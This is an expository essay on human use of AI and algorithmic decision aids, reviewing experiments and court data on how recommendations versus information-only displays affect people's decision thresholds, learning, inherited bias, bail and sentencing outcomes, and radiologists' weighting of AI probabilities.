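Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(69%) is about 0.5 and Z(93%) is about 1.5. Z(31%) and Z(7%) are about −0.5 and −1.5. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves and measures how well she tells guilty suspects from innocent ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her line. When c is 0, she is as likely to miss a guilty suspect as to accuse an innocent one, and when c is below 0, she accuses on less evidence.

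Suppose an analyst judges 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, and accuses 93 of the guilty and 31 of the innocent. Her d' is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The criterion, c, is in effect a person's own cut-off for accusing someone, and hers is −0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. Her colleague accuses 69 of the guilty and 7 of the innocent, so his d' is also 2, but his c is +0.5. Each of them is right about 162 of the 200 suspects, but she accuses more than four times as many innocent people as he does.

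Benk and Miller used word puzzles to test how a recommendation affects the criterion. Their 290 participants, recruited online in Britain, looked at sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The advice came from the language model GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. The researchers assigned them to five groups. One group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation: the first got it alone, the second with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was, and the third with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used Miller's hypothesis-driven design, which gave them tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

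Compared with the group without AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got only a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who got a recommendation and the exploration tools. All three differences were statistically significant. For people who got AI help without a recommendation, the criterion was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got AI help without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, about two thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds spent by those who got only a recommendation.

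The effect of the verdict is less certain than these figures suggest. The fairest comparison is between the two groups with exploration tools, since they differed mainly in the recommendation. Their criteria were 0.12 apart, about twice the standard error that Benk and Miller report for comparisons of this kind, so the result is borderline. The explanation seems to have lowered people's standards more than the recommendation alone did. A bank that adds reasons to its "refuse" recommendations so that officers will examine them more critically could make the officers less critical.

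Benk and Miller call the shift in the criterion a "hidden bias", meaning a change in how much evidence people require. It isn't discrimination, since the puzzles didn't involve groups of people. A lower standard isn't always worse. The participants were very cautious at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16, so recommendations moved them towards the neutral point of 0. Explanations lowered the criterion to 0.82, which for someone with a sensitivity of 1 would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 9%. That might be a good trade in a search for tumours, but it could be a terrible one in a criminal investigation.

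The connection with unfair treatment is indirect, and Benk and Miller did not test it. If a system suggests innocent people from one group more often, an analyst who needs less evidence to agree with it will accuse more of them.

Two other results bear on whether experienced staff would resist recommendations. People who got recommendations, alone or with explanations, lowered their criteria further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while the groups without recommendations did not. People who knew more about this kind of task were better at spotting themes but did not set a different criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. This goes beyond the result, because the participants were lay people and the result does not show whether recommendations influenced the more knowledgeable ones less.

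### Experts on their own ground

Mastrianni and colleagues studied experts doing a task close to their real work. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency clinicians and critical-care clinicians from six American hospital systems watched 12 simulated cases based on injured children a hospital had treated. As a voice reported each child's condition, the clinicians decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide.

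In three cases, participants had no AI support. In three more, a display listed the child's injuries and vital signs as a voice reported them, with abnormal values highlighted. In the other six, the same display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment when the report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | p-value |
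|---|---|---|
| Information against no support | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) | 0.15 |

The results only tentatively suggest that withholding the recommendation made the system less useful. The interval in the last row, which tests this comparison, runs from no benefit to twice the odds of a correct decision. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the verdict, because the risk prediction and the recommendation appeared together.

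The timing gives another reason for doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and gone on to the next case before it appeared. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, and two changed from right to wrong after an incorrect one. Among answers that clinicians settled while the voice was still speaking, 64% were correct in the cases with a recommendation and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because mistakes that clinicians later corrected no longer count among the early answers. Clinicians made few such corrections, so chance probably explains some of the rest.

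Mastrianni and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations, so the recommendations probably did not help by supplying the answer. They suggest that a recommendation worked more as a challenge, prompting clinicians who had already made up their minds to think again. One emergency physician said this made it useful even when the AI was wrong. A verdict that arrives after someone has formed a view may therefore cause less over-reliance than one that appears at the start.

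Eighteen of the clinicians took the recommendations into account and twelve ignored them. A surgeon objected that many of these decisions "are based on values and not data", an objection to verdicts that writers from Jeffrey to Zeiser have made. But in earlier interviews, another physician said that a label of "medium risk" would only make him wonder whether the treatment was recommended. Some clinicians also worried about the legal consequences of going against the system, and a surgical resident thought that junior doctors would find it harder to disagree with it.

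### What people learn from the advice

One argument for information-only design is that it may improve later decisions. A loan officer who has to work out for herself why an applicant is risky may become a better judge of the next one, but she may learn nothing if the system just tells her to refuse.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered one question about each fact before any help, one with help and one afterwards to measure learning. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the maximum possible, so someone who went from 50% correct to 67% gained 17 of a possible 50 points, or 0.34.

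In the first experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and gave the relevant fact as an explanation. People chose better while they had this help, but afterwards they had learned no more than a comparison group who were only told whether their answers were right (0.21 against 0.19, a difference that chance could explain). In the second, people gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation and explanation. They also chose better with the help but learned no more than the comparison group. The third experiment gave people the explanation without a recommendation. They chose better with the help and also learned more than the comparison group (0.34 against 0.14). A replication with new participants gave the same results.

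The researchers infer that people had to think about the explanation when it was all they had. The idea came from studies of navigation aids. In one, people who saw their position on a map without turn arrows found their way just as well as people given arrows, and learned more about the route. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained most from the explanations alone, so this format might widen the gap between staff who enjoy it and staff who don't.

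These results apply to the loan officer only to a limited extent. Gajos and Mamykina tested the two formats in separate experiments, so the formats can be compared only by how each did against a common baseline. Green arrows drew attention to the explanation in the explanation-only experiment, but pointed to the recommended answer in the others. The explanations also nearly gave the answer away, because anyone who read that avocados are a significant source of fat and saw avocado in one meal needed only one inference to choose it. Making that inference was enough for people to learn, but it would have given them little protection if the fact had been false. The facts were always true, and Gajos and Mamykina say that more work is needed on how the format holds up when the AI makes mistakes.

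Learning helps people only if what they learn is correct. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was positive or negative for an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive, and for the other half it was negative. An AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The label is strictly a flag, because it names no treatment, but it served as a verdict because participants had to choose between the same two labels.

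People rarely made mistakes without help. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, against 0.7 for those without it. In the second, the researchers turned the AI off after 60 samples and gave participants 25 more to classify alone. The AI group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples while the AI was on and 18% after it was turned off. The group that never used the AI misclassified 6% and 5% in the same two stages. The AI group also tended to put samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled, in the category that its bias favoured.

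The third experiment tested whether practice would protect people from the AI's mistakes. One group classified 40 samples alone before getting the AI, and its error rate on the 40/60 samples rose from 7% to 37% with the AI. The other group started with the AI, and its error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after the AI was removed. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many still followed it.

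A bank that removes "refuse" from its screens could go on refusing the same applicants for a while. Officers who have worked for years with a verdict biased against one group may have learned that bias themselves, and may now apply it when using the discretion that is supposed to correct it. How long this would last is unclear, because Vicente and Matute tested people minutes after the advice stopped, on a task they had only just learned. No group in their study received an estimate or evidence instead of a verdict, so the results don't show whether an information-only system would have passed on less of its bias.

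In a follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task to test whether a warning would help. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. While the AI was on, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the 40/60 samples, respectively. After it was off, they misclassified 7%, 13% and 19%. The 19% for the group given no figure is close to the 18% in the earlier study, so the inherited bias appeared again in a new sample. The warning that 20% were wrong significantly reduced errors in the later part of the assisted phase. Once the AI was off, the differences between groups were not significant in this experiment, and the warning had no detectable effect on how people classified the ambiguous samples.

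Students who received no figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true rate of 17%, yet they followed the AI's mistakes the most. They knew roughly how often it erred but not on which samples, although they could have told from the samples themselves.

A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased, which gave no figures, reduced the inherited bias in the second experiment. In the third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who had never had the AI. Physicians may have a related difficulty. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments that showed them what an AI had concluded about each patient and how the patient then fared. According to its subtitle, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

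## Bail and sentencing: how judges use scores and recommendations

Unlike most people in those experiments, a judge who releases a defendant against the AI's advice may have a lot to lose. American courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to see what happens when a state adds a recommendation to a score. Judges use the scores for both bail and sentencing. At the bail stage, soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home, which legally depends mainly on a forecast of whether he will come to court and stay out of trouble. At sentencing, after a conviction, the judge also has to decide how much punishment he deserves, which a forecast can't determine. Results from bail may therefore not carry over to sentencing.

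### Kentucky's bail judges

In 2011 Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking into jail, a court employee interviewed him, added up his risk score and presented the case to a judge, who decided in a few minutes. The judge's main choice was whether to demand money. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days there after his arrest in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500.

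The score came from 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A man with no confirmed local address (2 points), another open case (7), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would have scored 13, which was "moderate" risk. One missed court date for a traffic offence would have raised his score to 14 and made him "high" risk. The officer told the judge the level but not the points, and the level did not come with a percentage. The judge knew that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one but not by how much, so she could not have used the cut-off formula.

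In June 2011 a new state law advised judges not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning anyone with fewer than 14 points. It gave no advice about high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off, but before the law judges had set bail without money in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched their existing practice. The state chose 14 instead because it wanted less money bail.

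### Isolating the recommendation

Albright uses two methods to compare risk levels alone with risk levels plus a recommendation, drawing on more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She leaves out offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because fewer arrests for those offences would have changed the mix of defendants.

Albright's first comparison uses high-risk defendants as the control group because they never got a recommendation. Subtracting their change in lenient bail from the change for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants leaves an increase of about 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 31%. The method assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so before the law, but Albright has less than three months of data from that period.

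Her second comparison looks only at defendants close to the 14-point cut-off. After June 2011, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, though their risk was almost the same. The recommendation does not explain the whole gap, because defendants with 13 points also had a milder label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was already 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Defendants with 14 points got lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

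The 6.2-point estimate may still be too high, because part of it could come from judges hearing "moderate" for the first time. Officers did not have to mention the risk level until the law required it, so some judges may not have heard it before. To find out how many judges already used the levels, Albright compares defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, which lies between scores of 5 and 6. Both groups got no recommendation before the law and the same one after it, so a gap between them reflects the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of the two, 0.80, suggests that judges used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law.

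Albright then estimates the smallest effect the recommendation could have had. If only 80% of judges used the labels before the law, the full effect of the label at the 14-point line was at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. Getting the other 20% to use the labels could then account for at most about 1.6 points of the 6.2-point rise in lenient bail near the cut-off. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail there by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. Albright also looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low-risk, yet lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

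This is good evidence for the first premise, that people follow a verdict more than the same information without one. It probably overstates the effect of a recommendation that only appears on a screen, because Kentucky's had statutory authority and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Even so, if lenient bail rose by 15 points from 31%, judges required money bail in about half of the cases in which the state advised against it.

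The same figures are evidence against the fourth premise, that the information remaining without a recommendation does not influence the decision. Kentucky judges received no recommendations before June 2011, but a defendant just above the cutoff between "low" and "moderate" risk was 7.9 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail than one just below it. That gap is at least as large as the recommendation's effect at the other cutoff. The comparison is rough because the two cutoffs involve different defendants, but a state that withheld the recommendation and kept the labels would still have influenced bail.

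Lenient bail also freed fewer people than these numbers might suggest, since some defendants would have paid bail anyway. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small increase in pretrial releases under the same law, and the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits.

### Who takes the blame

Albright thinks Kentucky's law changed the consequences judges would face for a mistake. In her model, judges worry about mistakes the public can see, which come from lenient decisions. If the recommendations had only provided information about risk, the law should have had very little effect, because judges already had the risk levels.

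Suppose there is a 50% chance that a defendant cannot pay money bail and goes to jail, and the judge considers jailing him as bad as 20 units of blame. Requiring bail is then equivalent to 10 units of blame on average. If she doesn't require it, there is a 15% chance of trouble, for which she expects 100 units of blame, or 15 on average. She therefore requires bail. Now the legislature advises her not to, and she expects only 60 units of blame if things go wrong because she can point to the law. The average falls to 9, so she releases him without bail, though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

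The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Albright's data show that judges became more lenient but not why, and a judge might also follow a statute out of respect for the legislature. Albright does cite examples of people reasoning as the mechanism suggests. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that people can also be blamed for departing from a risk assessment.

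McLaughlin and Spiess work out what blame does to a judge's cut-off. Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved costs 10 and releasing someone who commits a crime costs 40. The formula from lending puts the cut-off at 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If the system recommends jail, a bad release also brings the judge criticism for having ignored the system. Call this extra cost 50, and the cut-off becomes

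10 / (10 + 40 + 50) = 10%

A judge who weighs everything and puts a defendant's risk at 15% releases him if she has no recommendation but jails him if the system recommends detention. She may have settled on 15% because his employer vouched for him in court, which the system could not know. The recommendation then makes her act as if she had not heard the employer. McLaughlin and Spiess show that losing such information can make a recommendation worse than no help at all.

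They get the same result from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A judge who treats the recommendation as her starting point and feels losses twice as strongly will count the 40 as 80 when she departs from the advice and is wrong. Her cut-off falls to 10/90, or about 11%, even if nobody audits or criticizes her.

Albright's version of the mechanism, in which following the advice protects judges, explains the change in Kentucky better than McLaughlin and Spiess's, in which judges are penalized more for a mistake if they departed from the advice. Kentucky advised leniency, so a judge who departed from the advice and was wrong had jailed someone harmless. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that this kind of mistake usually stays hidden, so judges are unlikely to be punished for it.

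McLaughlin and Spiess also conclude that if the judge already has the score, adding a recommendation only distorts her decision. This is a strong argument for information-only design, but it assumes that she and the designer agree about how bad each mistake is. They note that if the two disagree, a recommendation may improve decisions from the designer's point of view. The Kentucky legislature plainly disagreed with its judges. Anyone who thinks the judges were jailing too many people will see the recommendation's pressure as a benefit, because without it the judges would have kept their own cut-off for jailing defendants.

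### Immigration officers

The pressure can also favour detention, as it did when ICE stopped its tool from recommending release. Hausman points out that ICE officers are less free than judges because they answer to supervisors who can overrule them. This may be why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. In one criminal court system he cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of those to release, so fear of blame does not always make judges follow harsh advice. Override rates depend a lot on where the designer sets the cut-off, since judges will often override a tool that recommends detaining people they consider safe.

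ICE's records do not include race or nationality, so Hausman could not test whether the change affected some groups more than others. *Punishing with Impunity*, which uses other records of the same tool, reports that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer categories over time.

### Leniency for whom

The third premise is that people's discretion is less biased than the verdict would be. In a March 2024 draft of the Kentucky study, Albright finds that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterward, the white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it, although the same recommendation applied to both groups.

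The scores account for only part of the racial gap in lenient bail across all defendants. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4 and white defendants 5.3, mostly because Black defendants' records contained more missed court dates and more felony and violent convictions. If every judge had followed the advice exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from the way judges used their discretion.

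Most of that difference was between judges rather than in how each judge treated Black and white defendants. When Albright allows the response to the law to differ by judge, the racial gap in the recommendation's effect shrinks by three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, and judges there responded more to the advice. For each 10-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the response was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that elected judges in racially mixed counties may feel that the recommendation gives them less political cover. Other differences between counties could also explain the pattern, because the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for which counties are rural.

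The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the results by race. It also lowers the main estimate of the rise in lenient bail near the cut-off from 50% to 30–40%, because it makes a stricter allowance for judges who had not used the risk levels before the law. The racial results therefore deserve less weight than the overall effect.

If these findings are right, they complicate the case for withholding verdicts. Judges who had only the risk levels treated the two groups about equally, and the gap appeared when they got a recommendation they were free to reject. Without the recommendation, there would have been less inequality but more money bail for everybody, including Black defendants. A binding rule would have produced a smaller gap than the advice did.

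An algorithm's recommendation can also be biased. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates, from New York City data, that a machine-learning model would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, even though race was not an input to the model. A careful judge could in principle use her discretion to correct this, but real judges may not.

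### What judges do when they override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city made decisions more accurate by overriding algorithmic recommendations. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges saw both a risk score and a release recommendation, and the data run from October 2016 to March 2020.

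Researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a judge who releases 90% of defendants would see more misconduct than an algorithm that releases 60%, even if she were better at predicting it. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70 with the lowest scores. A judge who departs from the advice only because she prefers to release more people will match the algorithm in this comparison. She will do better only if she has useful information about individual defendants that the algorithm lacks.

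Judges jail some low scorers, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants, and some release far more of the low scorers than others do. Angelova and colleagues plot the misconduct rate among the low scorers each judge releases against the share that judge releases, then extend the pattern to estimate the rate if a judge released them all.

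Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They did not differ from the other judges in demographics, politics or experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

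The stronger and weaker judges overrode the advice about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant news, jailing more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

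So the third premise seems to hold for a minority of judges, and the others would probably have made better forecasts by following the advice. The study's measure of misconduct includes arrests, which can introduce label bias, though the result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. The judges had also seen a verdict before they departed from it, so the study does not show how well they would have done with a score alone. It still gives little reason to expect that more freedom would have helped most of them.

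### A randomised trial

Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that adds up points for nine risk factors and that Kentucky also adopted in 2013. The judge received the tool's scores and a bail recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases, and neither in the other half. Receiving them made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite the trial as finding that decisions made with the tool were generally more lenient for women and much stricter for men it rated as risky.

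A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. The algorithm on its own would have done worse than the judge, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people.

This result may not contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies test different parts of the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues give the algorithm each judge's release rate, so they test only how well it ranks defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis tests the recommendation, which also depends on the cut-off. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its cut-off is too low. If this explains the difference, the Dane County judge would have been right to use the scores and ignore the advice, which is what advocates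 of information-only design hope people will do. The trial cannot confirm this, because it had no group of cases in which the judge received the scores alone.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on judges and conclude that algorithms have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Kentucky's result is compatible with that, because its 30% to 40% rise means only about five more people in every hundred near the cut-off.

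### Sentencing in Virginia

At sentencing, a judge may have good reasons to depart from an accurate forecast. Virginia has a tool that scores people convicted of certain non-violent felonies and recommends alternatives to prison or jail for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first published in 2019, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores got longer sentences after the state introduced the tool and people with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Hausman reports from their study that judges overrode 57% of the recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27% of those not to.

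Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them higher scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. In Virginia they were reluctant to accept harsh advice about young defendants or lenient advice about older ones. These overrides would count as mistakes if measured only by reoffending, but a judge could reply that the sentence is also supposed to reflect blame, which the score leaves out.

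Mercy towards young defendants is the best case for discretion in the research on courts, but the same freedom lets judges favour other people. According to Albright's 2024 draft, Stevenson and Doleac also found signs of greater leniency for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked judges to sentence a fictional offender described as either relatively poor or relatively well off. Information about the offender's risk made judges less likely to imprison him if he was well off and more likely to if he was poor.

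Sentencing guidelines, which predate these tools, show how wrong recommendations can affect sentences. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence and found that the errors changed the sentences people received, even though judges were free to depart from the recommendations.

### Tools that only inform

Some courts give judges a sentencing information system, a searchable record of past sentences that offers no forecast or advice. In New South Wales, for example, a judge can look up an offence, narrow the search to offenders with a similar record who also pleaded guilty, and see a chart of the sentences they received. The judge can then choose a sentence within or outside the range shown.

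Such a chart can still pass on bias. If judges have punished one group more harshly for years, the chart includes those harsher sentences, and a judge who aims for the middle will repeat some of the pattern. Australia's High Court said in *Hili v The Queen* (2010) that a record of past sentences shows the range judges have used but does not show that the range is right. The middle of the chart also looks like the normal sentence, so a judge who does not want to stand out may treat it as a recommendation.

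The opposite risk is that judges ignore the tool. A similar system in Scotland's High Court fell out of use. Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing after years of public opposition, during which its sentencing commission cut the tool back until it did little more than flag some cases where the judge should seek more information about the offender. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this to counties' existing habits about when to order background reports, the commission's changes, which left the tool with little to offer, and the fact that the information often did not reach judges in a useful form, rather than to distrust of algorithms.

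A tool that judges ignore cannot pass its bias on to their decisions, but it is also useless. Pennsylvania's experience shows the risk of this when people try to make a system safe by removing whatever might influence its users. Adam and colleagues' laboratory study raised the same problem, since non-experts barely responded to its flags.

Even judges who pay attention to a score may not know how far to trust it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial tools typically score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to commit misconduct than to a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Tools in this range are useful but far from decisive. They add that very few studies check calibration, or whether people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend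 about 10% of the time. Calibration matters more than good ranking to a judge who wants to apply her own cut-off to an estimate.

### State v. Loomis

Courts have also had to decide how much a judge may rely on a risk score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, that they described groups of people rather than him, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

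In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. They may consider the scores on other questions, such as whether an offender can safely serve the sentence in the community, but may not treat them as decisive. Judges must also give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence on their own. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including that nobody had yet validated it on offenders in Wisconsin and that some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

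COMPAS gave the judge scores but no recommended sentence, so the court was in effect trying to keep an information-only tool from being treated as a verdict. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider the scores but may not rely on them. That distinction is hard to apply. A judge who has read "high risk" may view an old conviction more severely than she otherwise would, and then sincerely cite the conviction as an independent reason. In Kentucky, a change of label was enough to alter bail even when no recommendation came with it.

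The written warning may help a little, as the warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments did. Requiring judges to give independent reasons probably helps more, because a lawyer can challenge weak reasons on appeal. But the court accepted that the score had not affected Loomis's sentence largely because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and neither Loomis nor the court could check this.

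## Radiology: combining an AI estimate with one's own reading

Researchers can test how people use an estimate more easily in radiology than in court, because they can show radiologists old images with and without software, then compare their conclusions with a biopsy or the opinion of several experts. These studies are mainly relevant to the second premise of the argument for withholding verdicts, that people who get only an estimate weigh it well.

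### How to combine two probabilities

Suppose 20% of the patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, so the odds are 0.25. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and estimates a 60% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 1.5. Software that uses only the patient's blood tests estimates 40%, or odds of 0.67.

She might be tempted to settle somewhere between 40% and 60%, but that would be a mistake. Without the blood tests, the best estimate for this patient would have been 20%, the rate for everyone. The tests doubled it, so they are evidence of pneumonia, and she should become more confident. If the blood tests and the image are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives

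combined odds = her odds × (software's odds / starting odds)

This gives odds of 1.5 × (0.67/0.25), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Independence here means that among patients with pneumonia, those with a worrying X-ray are no more likely than the others to have worrying blood tests, and the same is true among patients without pneumonia.

Now suppose the software got its 40% from the same X-ray. She and the software have probably both responded to the same white patch, so multiplying the odds would count that patch twice. The 40% is a second, lower estimate from an image she has already judged. To combine the two estimates, she would need to know how often past patients with this pair of readings had pneumonia. If half of them did, the combined estimate is 50%.

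The same 40% should therefore raise her estimate to 80% in one case and lower it to 50% in the other. She can't tell which case applies from the number alone. She also needs to know what information the software used and how much its assessment overlaps with hers.

### Probabilities without a recommendation

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine an AI estimate with their own reading. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read old chest X-rays from a set of 324 Stanford patients. Alongside each X-ray, they saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. They used a slider to give their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

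The software, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gave probabilities without recommending an action, so the design was information-only. The researchers told the radiologists how accurate it was, explained that it used only the X-ray image, and showed them 50 examples of its output.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study treated the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answers. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, opacities in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

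The software scored 0.85 on the measure of ranking accuracy that researchers also use for pretrial tools, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the software's estimate and the radiologist's own reading scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the software's probabilities, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but on average they were no more accurate. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. History can help because a patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

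The software had no average effect because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with it when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner's judgements worse on average, so the radiologists must have been misusing the software's estimates.

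### The two errors

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that can be written as

combined odds = (her odds)^d × (software's odds / starting odds)^b

If b and d are both 1, this is the formula for combining independent evidence. An exponent below 1 means she gives that evidence less than its full weight. The researchers estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the software's much less. The researchers call this automation neglect.

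The other error is double counting, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the software's probability as new evidence and compared it with the starting rate, when they should have asked what it added to their own reading of the same image. A version of the model with this error fitted their answers much better than versions that allowed for the overlap.

For the patient with readings of 60% and 40%, the estimated exponents give odds of 1.5^0.88 × 2.67^0.26, or about 1.84, a probability of 65%. Because the radiologist gives the software too little weight, her estimate stays well below 80%, but it still rises from 60% when it should fall to 50%.

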